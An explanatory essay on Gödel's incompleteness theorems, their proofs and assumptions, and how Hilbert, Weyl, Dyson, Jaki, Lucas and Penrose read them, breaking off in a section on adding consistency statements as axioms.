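# Optimists and pessimists after Gödel: does incompleteness limit mathematics and machines?

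## What do Gödel's incompleteness theorems say, and what do they assume?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether something is a proof. The first theorem is that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. These results undermined the German mathematician David Hilbert's plan to put all of mathematics into a formal system and show by elementary means that it was free of contradiction.

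People have disputed for ninety-five years whether Gödel's incompleteness theorems are bad news. The physicist Freeman Dyson took them as a guarantee that mathematics will never run out of questions. Stanley Jaki, a Catholic priest and historian of science, took them as an obstacle to any final theory of physics, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from them that the human mind is not a machine. The cosmologist John Barrow's *Gödel and Physics* sorts such readers into optimists and pessimists. Their disputes tend to mix up three separate questions: whether anyone could ever complete mathematics, whether incompleteness hinders the mathematics people actually do, and whether minds can do what machines cannot. All three depend on what Gödel proved and under which conditions, so those need to be explained first.

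### Formal systems and the machines that list their theorems

A formal system has a language, which determines which strings of symbols count as statements. Some of these statements are axioms. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the system's rules. The last statement in a proof is a theorem. Checking a proof does not require understanding what the symbols mean.

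The lecture notes *Formal systems*, from an Oxford mathematics site, illustrate this with a toy system that has only the symbols M, I and U. It has one axiom, the string MI, and four rules: add U to a string that ends in I, double whatever follows an initial M, replace III by U, and delete UU. The list MI, MII, MIIII, MUI is therefore a proof of MUI. The string MU has no proof. A failed search cannot show this, because a longer search might succeed, but an argument about the system can. The axiom contains one I, and each rule leaves the number of I's unchanged, doubles it or reduces it by three. None of these steps can turn a number that is not a multiple of three into one that is. MU contains zero I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so the rules can never produce it. Gödel's theorems are also arguments about what a system cannot produce, though they concern much richer systems.

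A Turing machine, the idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, has a finite program and unlimited time and paper. Such a machine can list all the theorems of a formal system. It goes through every finite string of symbols in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof, and prints the last line of each proof it finds. It eventually prints every theorem, even if the system has infinitely many axioms, provided that it can check whether a given string is an axiom. Conversely, the statements that any Turing machine prints are the theorems of a formal system. In that system, a "proof" of a statement is the complete record of the machine's run up to the moment it prints the statement, and checking such a record is mechanical. An argument about formal systems can therefore become an argument about computers.

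Gödel did not have this general notion of a formal system in 1931. He proved his results for one particular system, which he called P, and for a wide class of its extensions. P combined the standard axioms for whole numbers with the logic of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In a 1963 note, quoted in Wilfried Sieg's *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020), Gödel credited Turing's work with "a precise and unquestionably adequate definition of the general notion of formal system". He wrote that, given this definition, both theorems hold for every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic.

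A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. ("F proves A" means that there is a proof of A in the system F, and "F refutes A" means that F proves the negation of A.) In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language. A system is *sound* if all its theorems are true. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, since a consistent system can have false theorems. A system is *complete* if it proves or refutes every statement in its language.

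A system is *decidable* if some machine can take any statement and correctly answer whether it is a theorem. The listing machine eventually confirms every theorem, but it can keep running forever without ruling out a non-theorem. If the system is complete and consistent, however, then for any statement A, either A or its negation eventually appears on the list. If the negation appears, A is not a theorem. Every complete and consistent system is therefore decidable, but so are some incomplete ones. Logicians also call a single statement undecidable in a system when the system neither proves nor refutes it. That is the sense in Gödel's title and in most of the arguments about him.

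### The two theorems

The language of arithmetic has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary, including "for all" and "there is". Its variables range over the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weakest system that logicians normally consider here is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, whose seven axioms govern S, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each formula of the language, and so infinitely many axioms, but a machine can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC, is much stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics.

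Using these, we can now state the theorems in their modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains in detail.

*First incompleteness theorem.* If F is a consistent formal system that contains Q, then there is an arithmetical statement that F neither proves nor refutes.

The second incompleteness theorem states that if F is a consistent formal system containing somewhat more arithmetic than Q (roughly, enough induction to reason about strings of symbols and proofs), then F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical statement that expresses that F is consistent.

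A theory also "contains" Q if the axioms of Q can be translated into theorems of that theory. Set theory has no symbol for addition, but one can define whole numbers as certain sets and prove the translated axioms about them. The results therefore cover ZFC and any extension of it that is consistent and whose axioms a machine can recognise.

### Coding proofs as numbers

Statements in a system of arithmetic are about numbers, not proofs. Gödel's first step was to give every string of symbols a number, so that facts about strings become facts about numbers. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* assigns 1 to the symbol 0, 3 to S, 5 to the negation sign, and larger primes and their powers to the variables, with similar codes for the other symbols. To code a string, one raises the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, … in turn to the numbers of its symbols and multiplies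 the results. S0, the formal name of the number one, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and SS0, the name of two, becomes 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1080. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, so anyone can work back from 1080 to SS0. A proof is a list of strings, and applying the same method to the numbers of those strings gives the whole proof a single, enormous number.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in his introduction to the 1962 English translation of Gödel's paper, compared Gödel's coding of formulas as numbers to Descartes's invention of coordinates, which lets one prove theorems about points with algebra. Gödel then wrote out a chain of 46 definitions in purely arithmetical terms, starting with "x is divisible by y" and working up to "x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y". The last one defines "x is the number of a provable formula" as "there is a number that codes a proof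 of the formula with number x". A machine can check whether any of the first 45 holds for given numbers by a calculation of limited length, but checking the last requires a search that might never end.

Even the weak system Q can carry out the limited calculations required. Let Proof(p, A) be the arithmetical statement that p is the number of a proof of A in F. F proves this statement when it is true and refutes it when it is false. Let Prov[A] be the statement that there is some p with Proof(p, A). Whenever F proves A, it also proves Prov[A], since it proves Proof(p, A) for a particular p. The incompleteness result depends on the fact that when F does *not* prove A, it is not guaranteed to prove the negation of Prov[A], because that would mean ruling out infinitely many numbers at once.

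### The Gödel sentence

The next step is to construct an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. Consider formulas with one blank in them, such as "x is even". Every such formula has a code number, and one can fill the blank with any number, including the formula's own. Now let D(x) be the formula:

*No number codes a proof of the statement one gets by putting x into the blank of the formula with number x.*

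D(x) has one blank, so it has a code number, which we call d. The Gödel sentence G is D(d). It is the statement that no number codes a proof of the sentence obtained by putting d into the blank of the formula with number d. That formula is D(x), so the sentence obtained is G itself. G is therefore equivalent to "F does not prove G", and F itself proves that G is equivalent to the negation of Prov[G].

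G is a statement about the existence of a number with a complicated arithmetical property. Popular accounts often describe it as a sentence that declares itself unprovable, which makes it sound as if it relies on the word "I", but the language of arithmetic has no such word. Gödel denied in a footnote that G was circular, because it concerns a definite formula, picked out by its number, and that formula then turns out to be G itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the construction guarantees only that G and the statement that G is unprovable have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

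Suppose F proves G. Then some number p codes the proof, and a calculation in F verifies this, so F proves Prov[G]. But F also proves that G is equivalent to the negation of Prov[G], so F proves that negation too, which makes it inconsistent. Hence, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

If F refuted G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G. But the previous step showed that no number does, and F can prove this separately for 0, for 1, for 2, and so on. F would then prove that a certain kind of number exists while refuting every instance. This is not an outright contradiction, because deriving one takes a finite proof, which can use only finitely many of these refutations. To exclude this case, Gödel assumed that F is *ω-consistent*, meaning that F never proves an existence claim while refuting every instance of it. All sound systems are ω-consistent, but some consistent systems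 are not.

The American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence, R, which is equivalent to the statement that for every proof of R there is a proof of the negation of R with a smaller code number. Suppose F is consistent. If F proves R, with a proof numbered p, then there is no proof of the negation. F can prove that none of the finitely many numbers below p codes a proof of the negation, and so F refutes R. If instead F refutes R, with a proof numbered p, then there is no proof of R, and F can prove that no number up to p codes one. F can therefore prove that any proof of R would have a number larger than p, with a proof of the negation (number p) below it. This is what R requires, so F proves R. Both cases contradict the consistency of F, so F neither proves nor refutes R.

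### A shorter route through the halting problem

One can reach nearly the same conclusion without building a special sentence. Turing showed that no machine can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a machine H could. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

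Let F be a consistent system that contains Q. If a program stops, the record of its run is a finite calculation, so F proves that the program stops. Since F is consistent, it can't also prove that the program runs forever, so every theorem of F of the form "this program never stops" is true. If F had such a theorem for *every* program that never stops, one could solve the halting problem by running a program while listing the theorems of F. Eventually, either the program would stop or the theorem that it never stops would appear in the list. Turing showed that solving the halting problem is impossible, so there must be a program that never stops but that F can't prove never stops.

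This version shows that incompleteness holds for any system whose theorems a machine can list, because no machine can list all and only the truths about machines. Incompleteness therefore does not depend on strange self-referring sentences. The proof still uses coding, though, to show that a system of arithmetic can express facts about programs.

### From the first theorem to the second

Con(F) is the statement that F does not prove 0 = 1, written ¬Prov[0 = 1]. An inconsistent system proves every formula, so if F does not prove this one, it is consistent.

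The argument above established that if F is consistent, F does not prove G. That argument used only elementary facts about numbers and finite lists, and a system with a moderate amount of arithmetic can reproduce it. As Michael Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, describes it, the proof of the second theorem essentially consists in carrying out, inside the system, the proof that if the system is consistent, then G. Logicians usually do this with three facts about Prov, which go back to the German logician Martin Löb:

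- (a) If F proves A, then F proves Prov[A].
- (b) F proves that Prov[A] implies Prov[Prov[A]]. This is fact (a) over again, now with its proof carried out inside F.
- (c) F proves that if Prov[A implies B] and Prov[A], then Prov[B].

The derivation is short. F proves "G implies not-Prov[G]", by the construction of G. By (a) and (c), F therefore proves that Prov[G] implies Prov[not-Prov[G]]. By (b), F proves that Prov[G] implies Prov[Prov[G]]. Taken together, a proof of G would lead to proofs of both Prov[G] and its negation, and so to a proof of 0 = 1. F thus proves "Prov[G] implies Prov[0 = 1]". Turned around, this is "Con(F) implies not-Prov[G]", and since F proves that not-Prov[G] is equivalent to G, the result is:

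**F proves: if Con(F), then G.**

If F also proved Con(F), one more step of logic would give a proof of G in F. But a consistent F does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(F) either, which is the second theorem. Gödel only sketched this proof and promised a sequel that he never wrote. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, according to Richard Zach's guide to the 1931 paper, *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*.

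Whether the second theorem applies depends on the exact wording of Con(F). Rosser's definition of "provable" counts a proof of a statement only if no proof of its negation has a smaller number. If F is consistent, this definition gives the same theorems as the usual one, but F can prove the consistency statement built from Rosser's definition. The second theorem holds for formulas that express provability in the natural way, and the usual test is whether they satisfy facts (a) to (c).

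A proof of Con(F) inside F would be weak evidence that F is consistent, since an inconsistent F would also prove Con(F). The theorem does not rule out a convincing proof of F's consistency by methods from outside F. But it does rule out a proof that uses only a part of F, which is the kind Hilbert wanted.

### What anyone can prove about G

The argument for the first theorem shows that *if F is consistent*, then F does not prove G, and G is therefore true. People often leave out the condition and say that G is true but unprovable, and that human beings can see its truth. Anyone who asserts G outright needs a further reason to believe that F is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false.

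F also proves the conditional, so a mathematician who studies F and a machine that lists the theorems of F both arrive at "if Con(F), then G". The mathematician gets further only by knowing Con(F). Most mathematicians would say they know Con(PA), because the axioms of PA are plainly true of the whole numbers and true statements cannot contradict one another. But nobody can tell just by looking whether an unfamiliar system with a million axioms is consistent. G is no easier to know than Con(F), since F proves the two equivalent, so anyone who argues that people have a special insight into Gödel sentences must explain how they know the system is consistent.

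### Theories that escape

Each condition in the theorems is necessary. The system must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and so is trivially complete. A machine must also be able to recognise the axioms. If one took *all* true arithmetical statements as axioms, the system would be consistent and complete, but no machine could tell which statements were axioms, so nobody could use the system to check a proof.

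The interesting exceptions to incompleteness are theories that fail the arithmetic condition. In 1929 the Polish mathematician Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable. Multiplication is repeated addition, but Presburger's language can express it only when the number of additions is fixed. One can write x + x + x for three times x, but not x times y with both left variable. As a result, one cannot define "prime number" in this language, or code strings and proofs as Gödel did. Thoralf Skolem, a Norwegian logician, found that whole numbers with multiplication alone also have a complete theory. It takes both operations together to produce incompleteness, and Barrow notes that adding more operations, such as exponentiation, produces no new kind of incompleteness.

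Elementary geometry is also complete. Alfred Tarski, another Polish logician, proved that elementary Euclidean geometry and the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, are complete and decidable. The theory of the reals has both operations, but no formula in its language is true of exactly the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is in this sense simpler than the theory of the whole numbers, even though the reals include them. So not every mathematical theory is incomplete, nor even every rich and useful one. Completeness may be of little practical help, though. Barrow points out that deciding a geometrical statement with n symbols can take a number of steps that grows as the exponential of an exponential of n.

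### Undecidable in one system, decidable in another

For each system F it covers, the first theorem gives a statement G that F can neither prove nor disprove. Other systems settle G, such as the one made by adding G to F as an axiom. The theorem applies to that new system too, which therefore has a Gödel sentence of its own. Calling a statement "undecidable" thus requires naming a system, unless the word means *absolutely* undecidable, beyond any proof that human mathematicians could ever find in any system they could come to accept. Gödel's theorems do not show that any statement is absolutely undecidable.

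One can also add the negation of G to F. If F is consistent, the enlarged system is consistent too, because otherwise F would prove G. But since G is true, the enlarged system has a false theorem, the negation of G. This is the standard example of a consistent but unsound system, and it shows that proving a system consistent does not guarantee that its theorems are true.

For one important class of statements, being undecidable settles whether they are true. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7 and 28 is 5 + 23. A machine can check this for any given even number by going through the finitely many pairs of smaller numbers that add up to it. Goldbach's conjecture is an example of a *universal arithmetical statement*, which logicians call Π1. Such a statement is a claim that every whole number passes some mechanical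 test, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false. Then some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and a finite calculation shows this. PA can carry out the calculation, as can the much weaker Q, so PA refutes the conjecture. The conjecture is therefore true if PA does not refute it. In particular, it is true if it is undecidable in PA, so a proof that it is undecidable in PA would also prove the conjecture.

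Goldbach's conjecture remains unproved, and Karazoupis (2026), in the December preprint *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still treats it as open. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved in September 2026 the weaker statement that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is also a universal arithmetical statement, as are G and Con(F). A single number that coded a proof of G would refute G, and one that coded a proof of 0 = 1 would refute Con(F).

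The inference from "undecidable" to "true" does not hold for arithmetical statements in general. For example, no single number could refute or confirm the statement that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. However long a stretch without such pairs one finds, another pair may lie further on. If someone showed that PA leaves this statement undecided, we could not infer from that alone whether it is true.

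## Who were the optimists and the pessimists, and where does Weyl belong?

David Hilbert was already an optimist about mathematics before Gödel proved his theorems. He thought mathematicians could in principle solve any precisely stated problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann Weyl* explains, he was answering the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had said of the limits of science *ignoramus et ignorabimus*, "we do not know and we shall not know". Hilbert replied that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*. In September 1930 he ended a speech in his home town of Königsberg with the words "We must know, we will know." Gödel had briefly announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in the same town the day before.

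The mathematician Hermann Weyl (1885–1955) took his doctorate under Hilbert and later succeeded him as professor at Göttingen. In *David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work*, Weyl remembered Hilbert's optimism and confidence in reason as "irresistibly contagious". Weyl himself is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist.

### What Gödel ended and what he left standing

Hilbert's programme, which he pursued systematically from 1922, was more specific than his general optimism. It was partly a response to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism. Brouwer accepted a proof that something exists only if it showed how to construct it. He also refused to assume that every statement about an infinite collection is either true or false. Mathematics would have lost many standard theorems under these restrictions, and Hilbert wanted to keep them all.

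Hilbert planned to prove a formal version of classical mathematics consistent, using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which even Brouwer would accept. He called concrete, finite statements, such as 2 + 2 = 4, "real". He called all others "ideal", such as the statement that some odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Ideal statements were supposed to work like the "points at infinity" where geometers let parallel lines meet, which simplify proofs without introducing errors about ordinary points. A consistency proof would show that ideal statements never lead to a false real one. Hilbert hoped in this way to "eliminate once and for all" the questions about the foundations of mathematics, according to a text that the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces.

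Gödel's first theorem ended the hope that one formal system could settle every arithmetical question. His second theorem ended the hope for the consistency proof Hilbert wanted, at least if the system can carry out the elementary reasoning Hilbert allowed, as most logicians think it can. Toader (2011), in *Objectivity Sans Intelligibility*, mentions two ways people have tried to rescue a revised version of Hilbert's programme, either by permitting stronger reasoning in the consistency proof or by securing less of mathematics.

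Hilbert also wanted a mechanical procedure to decide whether a statement follows from given axioms by logic alone. He and Wilhelm Ackermann posed this as the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, in 1928. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

None of this refutes Hilbert's belief that every problem has a solution that people can find. A statement undecidable in one system may be decidable in another, and Gödel seems to have shared some of Hilbert's confidence. Barrow quotes him as believing that a question undecidable now "may be decided in the future". Barrow is about right that Gödel "effectively killed Hilbert's programme", but the optimism behind it survived.

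### Ruins or foundations?

Sixty years later, two people who had studied logic as young men still disagreed about Hilbert's legacy. In "The Scientist as Rebel", an essay published in The New York Review of Books in May 1995, Freeman Dyson wrote that Hilbert, after thirty years of great work, had walked into "a blind alley of reductionism". According to Dyson, Hilbert dreamed that solving the decision problem would also solve all the famous unsolved problems, until Gödel proved that the decision problem had no solution.

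Saunders Mac Lane, an American mathematician who had studied logic in Göttingen from 1931 to 1933, replied in the issue of 5 October. He knew of no evidence that Hilbert expected one solution to yield all the others, including a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He also pointed out that it was Church who had settled the decision problem for the particular logic that Hilbert used.

Mac Lane knew the history better, but the dream that Dyson described makes mathematical sense. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is true exactly when Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms, does not refute it. Solving the decision problem would have meant finding a procedure that could determine what follows from any finite list of axioms. Whether or not Hilbert had this in mind, such a procedure would have settled Goldbach's conjecture, Fermat's last theorem and every other universal arithmetical statement.

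Mac Lane objected mainly to the word "reductionism". Hilbert had treated mathematics as marks on paper for the limited purpose of proving it consistent. Mac Lane argued that without that step there would have been no Gödel's theorem, definition of computability or Turing machine. This seems right, at least about Gödel's proof. Gödel could give proofs code numbers only because a formal system turns each proof into a finite string of symbols.

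Dyson conceded the facts but did not change his judgement. He wrote that a great deepening of mathematics had grown "out of the ruins" of Hilbert's programme, that Mac Lane would say "upon the foundations" instead, and that both could be true. He attributed the rest of the disagreement to temperament. Mac Lane liked to reduce mathematical concepts to their abstract components, while Dyson preferred to build concrete structures out of them. Dyson considered Gödel's construction of an undecidable statement a beautiful example of such building.

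### Barrow's two camps

Barrow also brings in psychology when he sorts people into optimists and pessimists. His optimists, with Dyson as the model, take Gödel's theorem as a guarantee that human investigation will never end. His pessimists are Stanley Jaki, J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. According to Barrow, they think Gödel showed that the human mind cannot know all, and perhaps not even most, of nature's secrets.

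This description fits Jaki fairly well. He argued that no mathematical theory of physics can prove its own consistency, so none can show that the world had to be as it is. Yet Dyson agrees with him that no fixed set of axioms exhausts mathematics, and neither expects physics to come to an end. Jaki infers a limit on physics from Gödel's theorem, whereas Dyson only *hopes* that the physical world is as inexhaustible as mathematics. Apart from that, they differ mainly in whether they like the conclusion.

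The description does not fit Lucas and Penrose, who were trying to prove the opposite. Lucas argued that for any consistent machine that produces arithmetical truths, a human can recognise a truth that the machine cannot prove. Penrose developed a similar argument and concluded that human understanding involves something that no computation can reproduce. If they are right, the theorem limits machines but not the human mind. They are therefore pessimists about machines and, if anything, optimists about people. Most logicians reject their arguments.

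So the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" combine several disagreements. Someone can doubt that anyone will ever complete mathematics and still be cheerful about its daily progress, or the other way round, and neither attitude implies anything about machines. It is more useful to consider each person's views on completeness, practice and machines separately. Even the question of whether mathematics can be completed is ambiguous. No single formal system can complete it, but Gödel's theorems leave open whether people could eventually answer every mathematical question, adding new axioms where they need them.

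### Weyl's crisis began before Gödel

Barrow gives Weyl as an example of how discouraging Gödel's theorem could be. He writes that Weyl described Gödel's discovery as a "constant drain on the enthusiasm" with which he pursued his research. The quotation comes from Weyl's 1946 article "Mathematics and Logic" in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, where it refers to something other than Gödel's discovery.

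Scholz (2022), in *Mathematical modernity, goal or problem?*, quotes the passage at length. After surveying several decades of research on the foundations of mathematics, Weyl concludes that mathematicians are less certain than ever about those foundations. He writes of their "crisis" that "We have had it for nearly fifty years", and he calls it a drain on his enthusiasm and determination. Gödel's paper was fifteen years old in 1946, so it cannot have started a crisis that went back to the late 1890s. *Halfway Up To the Mathematical Infinity* (2008) quotes the same lines and also presents them as the end of a review of work prompted by the discovery of logical paradoxes.

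The best known of these paradoxes is Bertrand Russell's, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Mathematicians could avoid such sets, but Weyl thought that a related fault ran through ordinary analysis, the theory of real numbers and limits. One of its basic theorems is that every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound, which is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. Weyl considered the usual proof a vicious circle because it defines this number by referring to all real numbers, including the one being defined.

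In *Das Kontinuum* (1918), Weyl tried to rebuild analysis without such definitions. He started from the whole numbers and allowed "there is" to range only over whole numbers and fractions, not over sets or real numbers. As a result, he had to give up the general theorem about least upper bounds. Three years later he abandoned his own system for Brouwer's intuitionism, in a paper called "On the New Foundational Crisis of Mathematics". He had announced the crisis ten years before Gödel's paper appeared.

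Intuitionism also disappointed Weyl. In *Philosophy of Mathematics and Natural Science* (1949), in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he praised the clarity of Brouwer's mathematics but found it almost unbearably awkward in more advanced theories. He wrote that the mathematician "watches with pain" as most of the building he had thought to be concrete dissolves into mist. Weyl attributed this pain to Brouwer's restrictions, not to incompleteness.

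### How much of the drain was Gödel's?

Barrow is still partly right, because Gödel's theorem made the crisis worse. By the late 1920s Weyl had come to think that Hilbert might succeed. Toader reports that in 1929 Weyl called the consistency of arithmetic a concrete and solvable problem, and described the case of analysis as serious but "not entirely hopeless". Two years later Gödel took away most of that hope. In the 1946 article Weyl called the incompleteness theorem a "terrific blow" to Hilbert's programme.

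But Weyl would probably have remained uneasy even without Gödel's results, because he had doubts about Hilbert's plan that a consistency proof could not have removed. According to Scholz, Weyl thought that such a proof might formally justify the use of infinite sets but would not explain what statements about them mean. He looked for that meaning in physics, where mathematical symbols help describe the real world alongside concepts such as energy and the electron. Toader says that after Gödel, Weyl argued that mathematics did not need a consistency proof, which suggests that his confidence did not depend on getting one.

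Weyl begins the sentence that contains the "drain" by saying of the crisis, "Outwardly it does not seem to hamper our daily work". He then says that the crisis made him lose enthusiasm and turn to fields he considered relatively "safe". At a conference dinner in Princeton in December 1946, he said that his "intuitionistic attitude" had directed him to those fields (*Hermann Weyl at the Princeton Bicentennial*). He had adopted that attitude around 1920, so it cannot have been a reaction to Gödel.

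Weyl recalled in the same speech that the number theorist Edmund Landau had once said Weyl ought to quit his job if he really believed what he preached. Weyl "did not draw such drastic consequences". As Scholz notes, his most influential work in pure mathematics, on the symmetry structures called Lie groups, began in the mid-1920s, a few years after he had declared the crisis.

Other mathematicians seem to have been less troubled. Weyl told his audience that he was surprised how little the crisis had disturbed the average mathematician, and asked how such people knew that they were building on rock. He said that mathematicians could not suspend all work until the foundations were settled, so they should proceed with caution and, where possible, prefer a proof that constructs an object to one that merely shows that it exists. He summed up the history of the foundations as "Move and countermove",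 with no final solution in sight.

The Princeton speech does contain a more pessimistic prediction about mathematical practice, but for different reasons. Weyl repeated a warning he had given in Bern in 1931. He feared that the mathematical substance his generation had been generalising and turning into axioms was close to exhaustion, and that the next generation would have a hard time. By 1946 he thought that mathematicians had met this challenge only in part. He added that the digging had perhaps become too hard without outside help, even from "such devilish devices as high-speed computing machines". Dyson's view was nearly the reverse, since he took comfort from the thought that mathematics can never run out of questions. This is compatible with Weyl's worry that it was running out of good ones, because Gödel's theorem guarantees that unanswered questions will remain but not that they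 will be interesting.

### Mathematics as a creative activity

Those who want to count Weyl as an optimist can point to another remark, that "mathematizing" may well be a creative activity of man, like language or music. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, quotes it without a source in *Quotations Hermann Weyl*. The remark comes from Weyl's 1944 Royal Society obituary of Hilbert, which MacTutor also hosts, under the title *David Hilbert*.

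Weyl writes that Brouwer has shown how far the intuitively certain falls short of what mathematicians can prove, and that Gödel has shown, conversely, that the intuitively certain goes beyond what any fixed formalism can prove. Directly after this comparison, Weyl says that the question of the ultimate foundations remains open and that there may never be a final objective answer. He then suggests that mathematics may be a creative activity whose historical decisions "defy complete objective rationalization".

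The remark is therefore a response to the failure of Hilbert's programme, and it can be read as consolation or as resignation. If mathematics is like music, it needs no final justification, but Hilbert had wanted one, and Weyl was writing Hilbert's obituary. The comparison sounds warmer in Princeton two years later, where Weyl calls mathematics, together with language and music, "the chief creative reaction of man to his universe", and says that it has been good to be a mathematician.

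Weyl's comment on the intuitively certain does not commit him to Lucas and Penrose's view that minds surpass machines. He says that intuition exceeds any *given* formalism, and one can accept this while thinking that some other formalism captures everything a human mathematician will ever find certain. Lucas and Penrose need the stronger claim that no formalism captures all of it.

### A clear sky in 1955

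The best evidence that Gödel's theorem in particular troubled Weyl comes from the last months of his life. *In 1955, Paul Lorenzen clears the sky in foundations of mathematics* (Coquand, Lombardi and Neuwirth, 2024) includes two letters that Weyl wrote after reading a new book by the German mathematician Paul Lorenzen. In one, to Atle Selberg, a colleague at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Weyl lists Brouwer's intuitionism, Hilbert's formalism and "Gödel's debacle", and says that Lorenzen may have found the best way out. He writes that from Lorenzen's standpoint Gödel's discovery "loses completely its disquieting character", which implies that it had disquieted him before.

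Lorenzen built analysis in levels. He began with a language for talking about fractions and used it to define sets and real numbers. He then set up a second language for talking about those, and so on. The least upper bound of a set of real numbers defined at one level may appear only at the next, but it always exists at some level. Lorenzen could therefore recover the theorem that Weyl had given up in 1918, without the circular definition. Weyl expected this method to yield all the essential theorems of analysis, even if it did not yield a consistency proof for a formal system. Gödel's obstacle to consistency proofs would then matter much less. Weyl wrote to Lorenzen on 23 September 1955 that he saw "a clear sky after long years of resignation".

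Gödel disagreed. The Institute asked him to assess Lorenzen, and in his draft report he called it entirely unjustified to say that Lorenzen had proved analysis consistent. He also thought that a satisfactory foundation for arithmetic needs abstract concepts, not only rules for handling symbols. He was "definitely opposed" to inviting Lorenzen, but the Institute still offered Lorenzen a place for 1957–58. Weyl had died in December 1955, before he and Lorenzen could meet. Lorenzen later replaced his levels with a simpler approach. Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator on foundations, reviewed that version in 1965 and found that analysis lost nothing essential by avoiding circular definitions.

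By the end of his life Weyl was no longer a pessimist about foundations, though his relief may have been premature. He had been one for most of the preceding decades, and Gödel's work was one of several reasons. He never claimed that incompleteness stopped mathematicians from doing their work.

The table below gives the six people's positions on the three questions. For Hilbert and Weyl, the middle column concerns the wider dispute over foundations.

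| | Can mathematics be completed? | Does practice suffer? | Do minds surpass machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | Yes, every problem has a solution | Only if mathematicians accept Brouwer's restrictions | Did not argue for this; sought a mechanical decision procedure for logic |
| Weyl | Doubtful; perhaps no final answer about foundations | Not outwardly, but the crisis drained his enthusiasm and steered his choice of fields | No clear position; intuition exceeds any given formalism |
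| Dyson | No, and this is welcome | No, there will always be new questions | Not part of his case for optimism |
| Jaki | No, and physics cannot have a provably final theory either | Not his concern | Yes |
| Lucas | Not by any one machine | Not his concern | Yes |
| Penrose | Not by any one set of mechanical rules | Not his concern | Yes |

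## What can mathematicians do when their axioms leave a question open?

In the autumn of 1978 Freeman Dyson lectured at New York University on the far future of the universe. In the printed version, *Time without end* (1979), he wrote that Gödel had proved that "the world of pure mathematics is inexhaustible". He meant that any finite set of axioms and rules leaves some meaningful mathematical questions unanswered. Dyson liked this conclusion. He was replying to the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had written that the universe seems more pointless the better we understand it. Dyson hoped there would always be "new worlds to explore", and he thought Gödel had proved this for pure mathematics.

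Dyson repeated the claim in a 2004 book review. Solomon Feferman, a Stanford logician who had worked for decades on ways of overcoming incompleteness, then wrote to The New York Review of Books to state the theorem's conditions more precisely. He also thought a different kind of inexhaustibility was much more important in practice. At any given time, people have proved only finitely many of the infinitely many theorems in any formal system for mathematics, and most progress comes from using accepted principles ingeniously. Dyson thanked him for the correction.

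Mathematicians can answer a question their axioms leave open by moving to a stronger system. Gödel's second theorem suggests an obvious first axiom to add: the statement that the original system is consistent.

### Adding consistency as an axiom

Someone who believes the axioms of PA should also believe Con(PA). PA does not prove it, but nothing stops this person from adding it as an axiom. The new system proves the Gödel sentence of PA, because PA already proves that Con(PA) implies it. The new system can't prove its own consistency, however, so the same step is available again:

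- PA₀ = PA
- PA₁ = PA₀ + Con(PA₀)
- PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁), and so on.

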